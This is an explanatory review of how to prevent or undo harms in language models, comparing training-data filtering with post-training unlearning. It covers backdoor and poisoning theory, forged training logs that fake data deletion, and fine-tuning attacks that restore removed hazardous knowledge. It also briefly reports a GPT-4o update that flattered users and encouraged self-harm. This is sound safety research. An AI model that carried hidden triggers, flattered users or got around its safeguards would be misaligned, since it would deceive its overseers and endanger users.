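# Stopping Harm in Training Data Versus Repairing the Model Afterwards

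## Where harm enters a model and the two places to act

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on an enormous amount of text. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until the model predicts that text well. Most of what the model can do afterwards comes from this text, and so do some of the harms it can cause. For example, a model may explain a dangerous laboratory method or recite a stranger's phone number because its training data included text of that kind.

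Developers can act at two points. Prevention at ingestion changes which data a model learns from. Remediation after training changes the weights of a trained model to undo an effect of its data. Much of the research on remediation is called unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned from certain data, or no longer has a certain capability.

### From web crawl to release

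The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, describes development as a sequence: collecting and curating data, pretraining, post-training, building the model into a product, deployment, and later updates. Most developers disclose little about the early steps, but a few fully open projects publish their data and code along with the weights, which lets readers see the relative sizes of the steps.

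*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such family of models, from the Allen Institute for AI. The team started with 252.6 billion web documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used simple rules to remove spam and adult sites, documents of extreme length, pages full of symbols or repetition, and text in languages other than English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Two thirds of these were exact copies of others. After the team removed the exact copies, near-copies and repeated passages, 9.7 billion documents were left, less than 4% of the original number. Nearly all of this filtering was meant to improve quality rather than remove dangerous content. But a filter for harmful content can be added at the same stage, using a rule or a classifier (a small model that sorts text into categories) to flag documents for removal.

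The next stage is pretraining, in which the model reads trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict each one from those before it. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, this took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialized chips, including two shorter closing stages on selected data. Post-training then took about nine days. Developers turned the text predictor into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, and by applying reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the whole run at $2.75 million in chip rental and say that building the base model takes over 90% of their computing effort. The largest commercial models cost far more. A developer can therefore redo post-training in days, but redoing pretraining means repeating most of the project.

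Remediation can happen during post-training or at any time after it. Developers also put filters around the finished product to block dangerous questions and answers. These filters don't change the weights, so they count as neither prevention nor remediation, but many deployed systems rely heavily on them.

The boundary between the stages is blurred because harm can now enter training data from the output of an earlier model as well as from the web. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence whose pretraining data included about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text generated by other models. The team left most of it unverified, without comparing the mathematics with reference answers or running the code. They reason that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of good tokens, and that the few bad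 ones amount to ordinary noise. That seems fair for arithmetic, since many correct sums elsewhere in the corpus outweigh a wrong one. It is less reassuring for a planted instruction or a leaked phone number, because nothing else in the corpus contradicts either of them.

### Four harms

Governments worry most about models learning hazardous knowledge. A model trained on enough virology papers might help somebody make a weapon, even though each paper was published openly and for good reasons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) study this risk with a harmless proxy, a set of exam questions on topics such as how scientists alter the genomes of large viruses.

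Poisoned data is material that somebody has planted on purpose. An attacker might publish web pages in which an odd phrase always comes just before computer code with a security hole, and wait for a crawler to collect them. A model that learns the pattern writes sound code unless the prompt contains the phrase. Behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present is called a backdoor. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal it, since the testers do not know the phrase.

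Memorization here means that a model has stored specific training text in a way that lets someone extract it. If the text includes personal data, someone could ask for a named person's driver's license number and get the right one. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) builds its experiments around questions of this kind, using invented people.

Biased or toxic behavior includes making every nurse a woman and every surgeon a man, or answering a rude message with a slur. Unlike the other harms, it can come from millions of sentences, most of them unobjectionable on their own, without any particular document being responsible.

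That difference may matter a great deal. Researchers distinguish between a model's knowledge, meaning what it knows or can do, and its propensities, meaning how it tends to behave. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well against precise technical knowledge because such knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, and works badly against propensities such as toxicity, which a model can display without knowing anything precise. This is speculation, offered to reconcile their own good results with other groups' disappointing ones. License numbers count as knowledge. Backdoors are harder to classify because the behavior is a propensity but may depend on a small, specific set of documents.

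### Why deleting the file leaves its effect behind

If a harmful document is discovered after training, deleting it from the dataset protects the next model but does nothing for the current one, because the document has already influenced that model's weights.

A single training step shows why that influence is hard to extract. The step replaces the current weights $\theta_t$ with

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla \ell(\theta_t; x_t)$$

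Here $x_t$ is the batch of text that the model reads at step $t$, $\ell$ measures how badly it predicts that text, $\nabla \ell$ is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Suppose the harmful document was in batch 1,000. It shifted a very large number of weights slightly. Step 1,001 started from those shifted weights, so the document altered that step and every later one. A developer who had recorded the original shift exactly and subtracted it at the end would therefore still not get the weights that training without the document would have produced.

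*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on the inner workings of these networks, and several of its findings suggest that it is hard to locate a harmful fact in a model and remove it. Single neurons, the small processing units that the weights connect, often respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so disabling one can cause unintended damage. Models can also store the same information in many components, so a component that strongly affects a fact when researchers interfere with it may be only one of the routes by which the model arrives at that fact. Even when researchers find a mechanism, they may not be able to control it.

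It is also hard to check whether an unlearning method changed the right weights, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a given fact, and using one location-finding method to grade another shows only whether the two agree. Boglioni and colleagues got around this by building models in which they knew the locations. They divided invented personal profiles into six groups and let the text about each group alter only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Then they ran leading unlearning methods and checked which weights changed. The methods did well when judged by the models' answers, but they were highly imprecise about which weights they altered, and later attacks brought the information back. When the researchers supplied the correct locations, even a simple method erased the data thoroughly, and the erasure withstood the attacks. Removing a fact after training can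 therefore work in principle, at least when the fact is stored in a specific set of weights, as these facts were because the researchers had assigned them there.

Developers can undo damage exactly by returning to a copy of the model saved before the trouble began, and they do this routinely during training. The K2 Team rewound the pretraining of their largest model to an earlier copy 40 times, mostly after sudden jumps in the prediction error. But the longest rewind covered only 4,217 of 450,000 steps, less than 1% of the run. When harmful text is scattered through the whole corpus and discovered months later, developers have no convenient copy to return to. The remaining option is to filter the data and train again, which Boglioni and colleagues call the most straightforward solution but rule out because of its cost.

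### What each choice risks

Acting early avoids all of this, provided the developer has thought of the harm in advance. That is hard to do because filtering happens before there is a model to observe, so someone has to decide which documents would be harmful without seeing their effects.

Even a familiar harm takes judgment to define. When Ettinger and colleagues removed personal data from a collection of academic PDFs, they found that they could not decide what to remove by looking only at the information itself. A conference paper gives its author's name and employer, and a bank statement may give the same two facts. They therefore considered whether a document was of a type that people intend for the public, and removed 4.9% of the pool on that basis.

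A filter can remove harmless documents or miss unwanted ones. Its precision is the share of flagged items that are truly unwanted, and its recall is the share of unwanted items that it flags. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately favored recall over precision. Their stricter filter dropped any document containing two or more terms from a list of suspect words, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, many of them benign. Filtering itself takes little compute; their more elaborate two-step version used less than 1% of what training did. Correcting a bad filter can take much more, because, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out, the problem may become apparent only at the end of a long training run, and developers may then have to start over. Even a good filter can fall short, because removing documents controls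 what the model is trained on and only indirectly what it learns. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) makes this point and argues for a course between filtering and later repair, in which developers actively suppress a subject during pretraining.

The great advantage of acting late is that developers can target behavior people have already seen. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main chat models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and sometimes encouraged self-harm. A filter on raw text seems very unlikely to have prevented this. Late repair is also faster, taking days, whereas pretraining takes weeks or months.

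Repairing a model after training may only hide the problem. Jain and colleagues concluded in 2023 that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them, which a little more fine-tuning can remove. Later attacks have mostly supported this. According to Casper and colleagues, independent testers have consistently undone the best removal methods, sometimes within a few dozen steps of further training and at most within several hundred. It is still unclear whether current tools are inadequate or late repair is inherently limited. The experiment with assigned locations gives only limited support to the first explanation, because its setting was artificial.

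### Why open weights sharpen the question

How much a hidden harm matters depends on who holds the model's weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and people use the model through a website or a programming interface. The developer can filter what goes in and out, watch for misuse, and withdraw a version that causes problems, as OpenAI did when it replaced the GPT-4o update with the previous version. A harm that is hidden but not removed may therefore stay hidden. However, some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through an interface, and researchers have used this access to strip safeguards.

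Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model. Its developer may supply input and output filters with it, but Casper and colleagues note that a user can trivially switch them off. Any protection that remains after release therefore has to be in the weights themselves. The developer also cannot recall the copies. Casper and colleagues give the example of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI with more than 3 million downloads a month when they wrote, for which nothing like the GPT-4o reversal was possible. Users can also carry out adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training meant to restore a capability that a safeguard removed. Thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

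Enough training on enough data will defeat any safeguard, since a model can learn even a subject that was absent from its original training data. It is therefore more useful to compare safeguards by how hard they are to defeat and how much they impair the model's other abilities.

The pressure used to test a protection depends on the harm. For hazardous knowledge, it is usually adversarial fine-tuning. Glarou and Jaggi, who use medicine as a harmless substitute for hazardous knowledge, count how many tokens of medical text an attacker must train the protected model on before it predicts such text as well as an unprotected one. For a backdoor, testers present the trigger after the supposed repair. For personal data, they rephrase the question or retrain the model on related material, and for bias, they try situations that the correction did not cover.

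Side effects need measuring just as carefully, and an average over general tests can miss them. Glarou and Jaggi also check biology, the field closest to the one they suppress, because damage is most likely to show up there.

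## What theory says about undoing the effect of data

A perfect repair, which researchers call exact unlearning, would give the developer the model they would have had if the harmful data had never been in the training set. But the starting weights and the order of the data are random, so two training runs on the same data give different models, and no single set of weights is the right answer.

The definition therefore compares probabilities. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, write $D$ for the training data, $F$ for the forget set (the data the model should lose) and $R$ for the retain set, which is everything else. A method is exact if

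$$\mathcal{L}(\mathrm{Unlearn}(\Theta_D, F)) = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$$

Here $\Theta_D$ is a model trained on all the data, $\Theta_R$ is a model trained from scratch on the retain set, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the distribution, or how likely each possible model is. An exact method produces each possible model with the same probability as retraining would.

Exact unlearning can't do better than filtering out the same documents before training, because its target is the model that filtering would have produced. Waiting until after training may still lead to a better choice of documents to remove.

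Approximate unlearning allows a small gap. If $\Theta'$ is the repaired model, then for every set $S$ of possible models

$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta$$

and the same must hold with $\Theta'$ and $\Theta_R$ swapped. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two probabilities can differ by about a tenth. The term $\delta$ allows for rare exceptions, and setting both numbers to zero gives back exact unlearning.

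Some approximate methods have a proof that they meet this standard. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 works, describes the usual approach, which is to adjust the weights to cancel the forget set's influence and then add random noise to mask whatever is left. The proofs are easiest for simple models whose training has a single best solution. For deep networks, the certified methods fine-tune on the retain set while adding noise. Many of the methods used on language models have no such proof. They lower the probability of certain answers or train the model to refuse, and Yoon and colleagues point out that neither guarantees a match with a retrained model.

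### Retraining only part of the model

Retraining from scratch without a record removes its effect exactly, but takes a lot of computation. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that reduces this computation by preparing for deletions before training starts. The method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' votes to produce each answer. The models never exchange information, so to delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. Each model also trains on its shard one slice at a time, and the developer saves the weights before adding each slice. Retraining can then start from the weights saved just before the slice containing the record was added.

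Suppose there are 20 shards and the developer handles ten random deletions as one batch. Each deletion misses a given shard with probability 19/20, so all ten miss it with probability $(19/20)^{10}$, or about 0.60. Each shard then has a 40% chance of needing retraining. On average, about 8 of the 20 shards need retraining, which takes 40% of the computation of a full retraining, before any further reduction from slices. With 60 deletions, about 19 of the 20 shards need retraining.

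Splitting the data also makes each model weaker. Bourtoule and colleagues tested 20 shards of 50 slices each. SISA handled eight deletions from a shopping dataset 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 deletions from a dataset of house-number photographs 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder task with 1,000 categories of photograph, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions, and the share of images whose correct label was among the model's top five predictions fell by 19.45 points. The loss of accuracy was much smaller when every shard's model started from one already trained on public data. This helps little with language models, because the harmful text is often in the pretraining data, and SISA can't remove anything from the shared starting model.

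Scale is also a problem. Bourtoule and colleagues cite evidence that deletion requests amount to roughly one in a million records, which would be about 9,700 requests for a corpus like Olmo 3's, with 9.7 billion documents. In their experiments, sharding stopped saving time at about three requests per shard. To save time when handling all 9,700 requests in one batch, a developer would therefore need more than 3,000 separate models, each trained on about 3 million documents. Models trained on so little data seem very unlikely to combine into a good chatbot.

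The scheme suits hazardous knowledge and bias even less well, because the relevant text would probably be in every shard. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping the records that people are most likely to want deleted into a few small shards. This could work for personal data that a company may use until somebody objects. But the developer has to identify the data in advance, and a developer who can do that for hazardous text could filter it out before training.

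### Why the weights cannot prove a deletion

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that when a company says it has deleted someone's data from its model, nobody can confirm this by examining the final weights.

Their argument starts from the fact that each training step uses the average effect of a batch of examples, and different batches can have almost the same average. For every step that used the person's record, the company can look for a substitute batch that lacks the record but moves the weights to almost the same place. It then writes the substitute into its training log and leaves the model alone. An auditor who replays the log will accept a forged step if

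$$\lVert w_{t+1} - g(w_t, \tilde{x}_t) \rVert \le \epsilon$$

where $w_t$ and $w_{t+1}$ are the recorded weights before and after the step, $\tilde{x}_t$ is the substitute batch and $g$ is the training rule. The auditor has to allow some tolerance $\epsilon$ (a different quantity from the $\varepsilon$ above), because different chips round numbers differently. The same weights are now consistent with having used the record and with never having used it. If "these weights could have come from training without the record" counts as deletion, the company can comply by doing nothing.

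Thudi and colleagues proved that such substitutes exist when the company can use very large batches and keep collecting data of the same kind. They also tried the forgery on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. By picking the best of many random batches of 1,000 images, they got within about $10^{-6}$ of the recorded weights. They don't claim that this would fool every auditor, and a digit recognizer is far smaller than a language model with billions of weights. But however much computation forgery takes, exact unlearning is a property of a procedure, so an auditor has to check that the company carried out the procedure.

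The argument also counts against prevention. A developer who claims to have filtered out certain documents can't prove it from the weights or the training log either. Outsiders can, however, sometimes find evidence that a model was trained on a particular document. If the model outputs a license number that appeared in only one document, it was almost certainly trained on that document.

### Differential privacy and repeated data

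Another approach is to limit how much any record can influence the model in the first place, so that there is less to undo. A training procedure $M$ satisfies $\varepsilon$-differential privacy if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

This is almost the same inequality as in approximate unlearning, but it compares training with a record to training without it. A model trained this way therefore meets the approximate standard for any single record before anyone asks for a deletion. Bourtoule and colleagues don't accept this as forgetting, because the record's influence is small but not zero. Zero influence would require $\varepsilon = 0$, and then the model could not learn from its data at all.

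The guarantee weakens quickly when several records carry the same information. A dataset containing ten copies of a document can be turned into one containing none by removing the copies one at a time. Each removal can change the probability by a factor of up to $e^{\varepsilon}$, and the factors multiply, so the bound for $k$ records is $e^{k\varepsilon}$, which is called the group property.

Suppose $\varepsilon = 1$ and that, without a certain phone number in the data, one training run in a million would produce a model that gives the number correctly. If the number is in one record, the guarantee allows that chance to rise by at most a factor of $e$, about 2.7, so at most 2.7 runs in a million would produce such a model. If the number is in ten records, the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the upper bound rises to 2.2% of runs. With ten records and a starting chance of one in 10,000,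 the bound would be above 100%, so it would place no limit on the risk. The true risk may be far below these bounds for ten records, but the guarantee doesn't show that it is.

Removing duplicates before training, as the Olmo 3 team did, can therefore strengthen the guarantee considerably. But deduplication won't catch a phone number that appears on ten otherwise different pages. Differential privacy was also never meant to hide what thousands of records have in common, so it offers essentially no protection against hazardous knowledge repeated across a scientific literature or a stereotype present in millions of sentences.

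### Correcting a biased predictor

For bias, the theory is more favorable to repairing the model afterwards, at least for models that make yes-or-no decisions. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt and colleagues study a fairness condition called equalized odds. A bank meets this condition if it approves loans for the same share of men as women among people who would repay, and also among people who would not.

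They meet the condition with a step after training. The bank chooses a decision rule that uses only the finished model's score for each applicant and the applicant's group. The rule typically sets a different cut-off for each group and sometimes includes a random element. The model's weights don't change, so this is closer to filtering the output than to unlearning. A late fix like this can still match an early one if the score is close to the best possible estimate of the chance of repayment. The corrected rule is then about as accurate as any rule that satisfies equalized odds.

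Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, showed how badly the method can do when that condition fails. In a version of their example with concrete numbers, half of all applicants repay. Group membership matches repayment in 95% of cases, and payment history matches it in 90%. A model trained only to minimize wrong yes-or-no answers will use group membership and ignore payment history. The correction step then has only group membership to work with, so it can equalize the error rates only by treating everyone alike, and the result is right half the time. A model that used only payment history would have been right 90% of the time and satisfied equalized odds.

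The useful information was in the data, but the finished model had lost it. A model that reported a good probability instead of a yes or no would have kept it, so the two results don't conflict. Woodworth and colleagues also found cases where a limit on the model's form causes the same failure even when the model is trained to estimate probabilities. They conclude that fairness has to be part of training, though they recommend a correction afterwards too. They proved that finding the best fair yes-or-no classifier is computationally hard in general, so building fairness in during training has its own difficulties.

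Repairing a finished model has done well in practical tests. For *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models on tables of survey data, mostly from the US census, to predict outcomes such as income and health insurance. They took the most accurate model, ignoring fairness, and adjusted its cut-offs for each group. This matched or beat every method they tested that altered the data or the training, and the methods that altered the data did especially poorly. Hardt was defending his own method, but the number of models makes the result hard to dismiss. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) reports a similar but narrower result on a standard income dataset, where decision rules applied to a finished model's estimates clearly beat one training-time method.

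Cruz and Hardt think the counterexamples didn't show up because modern methods produce nearly optimal scores on tables of this kind. They did not test images or text. A more basic obstacle to applying the result to chatbots is that equalized odds requires a known right answer and a known group for each decision, and a story in which the nurse is a woman, for example, has neither.

### Backdoors that nobody can find

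The most pessimistic theorems are about backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a dishonest company hired to train a model for a client, such as a bank, can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will reveal.

The first backdoor construction works with any model. It adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If part of an input is a valid signature for the rest, the check determines the output. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, as most of cryptography already does. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A client who can only query the model cannot practically find even one input that triggers the backdoor. Someone who inspects the network might notice the check but still couldn't produce a working trigger.

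Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the second construction withstands inspection of all the weights and the training data, but only for certain simple networks with one hidden layer. The dishonest company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof for the main version assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve.

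Further training may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but ordinary fine-tuning leaves its weights unchanged. It is not known whether the backdoors in their second construction can survive fine-tuning.

These theorems are about a dishonest trainer, whose data can be perfectly clean, so filtering it would achieve nothing. An attacker who can only publish poisoned web pages is much weaker, and Kaneko (2026) proved one limit on such attacks in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If training on labeled examples installs a secret rule for what counts as a trigger, then the same training is a way to learn that rule, and a defender with equally many labeled examples can repeat it and recover the rule. Poisoning therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for anyone to learn. Kaneko tested this on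 four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret rule was simple, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

The result assumes that the defender has full access to the model, that the secret rule enters training only through the labels, and that the training examples are of the same kind as the inputs that later set off the backdoor. It also assumes that the defender has a representative sample of triggers. This is probably the hardest condition to meet in practice, since a developer who suspects nothing has no such sample. A defender who learns the rule would still have to remove the behavior.

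It may be possible to remove corruption from a model's answers without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. Their simplest case is a model that predicts a number, where the true answer is close to a linear function of the input. An attacker may have corrupted the model's answer at a particular point, so the defender picks two random points on a straight line through it, asks the model about those, and extrapolates back to the original point. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median. The points are chosen so that each one, on its own, looks like an ordinary random input. An attacker could therefore spoil these answers only by making the model wrong on many ordinary inputs, which the defender can check for directly.

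This method assumes nothing about the model except good average accuracy. It also requires the true answers to be close to a simple function that the attacker didn't choose, and the inputs to follow a known distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues give methods for linear functions, polynomials and a class that includes shallow decision trees. The accuracy requirement can be strict. With 100 input features, the basic linear method requires the model's usual error to be 2,000 times smaller than the error the method guarantees at the chosen point.

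The two Goldwasser results are compatible because a defender who can rebuild the right answer from other answers doesn't need to know whether a backdoor exists. But there is no known way to work out the right reply to one prompt from a chatbot's replies to random, unrelated prompts. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence, and for language models, the theorem about removing backdoors seems much further from practice than the one about hiding them.

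### Deleting data is different from deleting a capability

The formal theory of unlearning assumes that the forget set, the data whose effect is to be removed, has already been chosen. That is reasonable when someone asks a company to delete their medical record, but much less so when a government wants a model to forget how to make a bomb, because nobody has a list of the responsible documents and someone must decide whether ordinary chemistry should go too. Yoon and colleagues argue that these are different problems and that "machine unlearning" should refer only to the first. In their view, reducing hazardous capabilities is a decision about what a model should be able to do, and it should not be judged against retraining without a chosen set of documents.

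A developer can achieve either goal without the other. Deleting the data can leave the capability in place, because the same fact may appear elsewhere in the retain set. Cooper and colleagues raised this problem in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), which Yoon and colleagues cite. Even a perfectly unlearned model would still answer questions about that fact, which satisfies a deletion request but doesn't keep the answer from a bomb-maker. Filtering the data before training has the same weakness, since it produces the same model as perfect unlearning.

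A developer can also block the capability, or appear to, while the data's influence remains. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trains a model on another company's worked mathematics solutions without permission. If the developer later makes the model refuse the questions in that dataset, the model will appear to have forgotten them in a simple test. But it may still be better at mathematics in general because of that data. The strict definition requires removing that improvement too, even though nobody thinks skill at mathematics is harmful.

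One reply is that refusing to answer is good enough, and that retraining a large model for comparison costs too much anyway. Yoon and colleagues accept that refusal is often a sensible goal, but they want developers to call it refusal. The distinction matters because it determines what a test should measure. For personal data, the test should compare the model with one that was never trained on the record. For hazardous knowledge, that comparison can be misleading, and it makes more sense to test whether anyone can still get the dangerous answer or train the model to give it again.

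With poisoned data, the two goals mostly coincide. If the developer can identify all the planted documents, retraining without them should also remove the backdoor, since ordinary text is unlikely to teach the same response to the same odd phrase. Methods that use less compute are meant to reproduce that result, but in tests that Yoon and colleagues cite, they often left the planted behavior in place.

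## Attempts to remove knowledge after training, tested by attack

Since 2024, researchers have tested unlearning on hazardous knowledge by attacking the repaired models. They fine-tune a model until it fails questions about a dangerous subject, and then they or another group try to make it answer them correctly again, which has nearly always worked.

### Harmless questions in place of dangerous ones

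*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests for dangerous knowledge indirectly, using multiple-choice questions about knowledge that lies close to the dangerous kind. A direct test would need dangerous questions with correct answers, and publishing those would help people who want to cause harm. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. A cyberweapon, for example, needs a payload, a trigger and a way to spread, so a question might cover one of these parts without explaining how to combine them. The team spent more than $200,000 on the questions, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. For biology and chemistry, two more experts judged whether each question revealed too much.

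The public release has 3,668 questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026). Each question has four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25% right. Most unlearning research reports the biology score, because models do well on biology before unlearning and so have more knowledge to remove.

Li and colleagues also tested the proxy by privately giving two models 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about the same on these questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is good evidence that a method that lowers the public score also removes similar but more dangerous knowledge. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model may know many separate facts and still be unable to combine them into a workable plan.

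### Two ways to disrupt a model's activations

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Li and colleagues published their benchmark with an unlearning method that corrupts these activations. Their first version pushed the activations in a direction meant to represent a novice's ignorance of the subject. Later researchers tested RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), a version that uses a random direction instead.

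Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, write the quantity that RMU minimizes as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim F}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert M_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim R}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert M_\theta(t) - M_{\mathrm{ref}}(t)\rVert^2\right]$$

$F$ is the forget set, $R$ is the retain set, and $L_x$ is the number of tokens in a text $x$. $M_\theta(t)$ denotes the activations that the model under repair produces for token $t at one chosen layer, and $M_{\mathrm{ref}}(t)$ denotes those of an untouched copy. $\mathbf{u}$ is a fixed random vector, and $c$ sets its length.

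The first term shrinks as the activations for hazardous text approach $c\,\mathbf{u}$, a meaningless vector that is the same for every text. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, penalizes any change to the activations for harmless text. The training alters only a few of the lower layers. The layers above them still work, but on hazardous text they receive noise and turn it into gibberish. Łucki and colleagues found that once a hazardous term appears, RMU distorts the activations for the rest of the prompt, almost like a switch.

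RMU appears to work very well. When Li and colleagues tested it on Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, it cut the biology score from 64.4% to 29.9%. The score on MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, fell by only one point. Scores in neighboring subjects can fall much more. When they applied their first version of the method to the same model, its college biology score barely changed, but its score on MMLU's virology questions, which are introductory and harmless, fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, slightly worse than guessing.

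Circuit breaking, which Zou and colleagues introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), is meant to interrupt a model that has begun to write something harmful. It also holds the activations for harmless text in place, but it has no fixed target for harmful text. Instead it penalizes any resemblance to the original activations:

$$\max\big(0,\ \cos(M_\theta(t), M_{\mathrm{ref}}(t))\big)$$

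The cosine is 1 when the new and old activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so training pushes them apart until they are at right angles. The new activations then no longer represent the harmful content in the directions that the later layers learned to use. Zou and colleagues report that the activations often become much larger as well, although the training does not directly control their size. Some developers combine circuit breaking with data filtering.

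### What refusal training leaves in place

Most chatbots rely on a simpler method, training the model to refuse. As a comparison, Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned Zephyr-7B on questions about hazardous biology, marking a refusal such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" as the better reply and the correct answer as the worse one. This training makes refusals more likely but does not reward the model for losing the knowledge.

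The biology score nevertheless fell to 27.9%, lower than with RMU. Łucki and colleagues had tried to keep refusals from affecting the score by counting whichever of the four letters the model rated most likely, whether or not it would have answered. On the benchmark alone, ordinary refusal training appeared slightly better at unlearning than RMU, which was designed for it.

When the activations of the middle layers were translated directly into answers, the refusal-trained model got 48.2% right at its best layer, and the RMU model got 31.8%. By this measure, RMU reaches deeper into the model than refusal training, but a low score in the middle layers doesn't show that the weights have lost the information.

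### Retraining on some facts to look for others

A model that fails to answer a question may have lost the answer, or the answer may still be in its weights but not come out under ordinary questioning. Retraining the model on the missing facts can't show which is true, because the retraining would teach them again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem by retraining on some of the facts and testing on others.

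They start from a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity helps in guessing another. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949, a model that had truly lost the date should have ended up with the same weights, apart from random variation in training.

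Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment. They took facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of events in the twentieth century, and divided them into five groups of 157. They applied an unlearning method to all five groups, retrained the model on four of them (628 facts), and tested it on the fifth. The retraining should improve the model's answers on the fifth group if unlearning had only suppressed the facts, but not if it had removed them.

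The experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, with RMU and two other unlearning methods. For facts learned in pretraining, retraining restored the model's accuracy on the held-out group to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. Stronger unlearning made little difference. In one test, RMU was made so strong that the model scored only 25% on knowledge it was supposed to keep, and retraining still brought back most of the "forgotten" dates.

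The 88% includes lucky guesses, so it slightly overstates the recovery. If the original model scored 80%, the repaired model would score about 70% after the attack. Guessing accounts for 25 points of each score, so about 45 of the other 55 points, or a little over four fifths of the knowledge, would have returned.

Deeb and Roger got a different result with invented birthdays, which they taught the model by fine-tuning and then tried to remove. RMU failed again, but the recovery rate was below 35% for the other two methods. Guessing would give at least 25%, so very little of the removed knowledge had returned. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, which makes them easy to remove. If so, tests built on invented facts will tend to make unlearning look more effective than it is. Such tests are common because invented facts are convenient and safe.

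### How little it takes

Łucki and colleagues tested how much harmless training it takes to undo a repair. They fine-tuned the repaired models on ten examples from the retain set, which covers general biology but not the hazardous topics. The RMU model's score rose from 29.9% to 61.6%, close to the original 64.4%. The refusal-trained model recovered to 57.0%. A third model, repaired with negative preference optimization (NPO), which makes unwanted answers less likely, recovered to 52.7%. With 1,000 harmless examples, all three recovered fully.

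NPO resisted the attacks best, and Łucki and colleagues saw signs of deeper unlearning in it. It also damaged the model's general knowledge more than any other method except refusal training, lowering the MMLU score by six points.

These results also matter for developers whose customers fine-tune models for ordinary purposes. A hospital that fine-tunes an unlearned model on its own records might restore the hazardous knowledge without meaning to or noticing.

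Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B and saved 65 models at different stages. They tried 11 attacks on each model, five that used only prompts and six that tampered with its activations or weights. The table gives WMDP biology scores for the best model from each of four methods, and a separate score for its conversation quality.

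| Model | After repair | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation (out of 10) |
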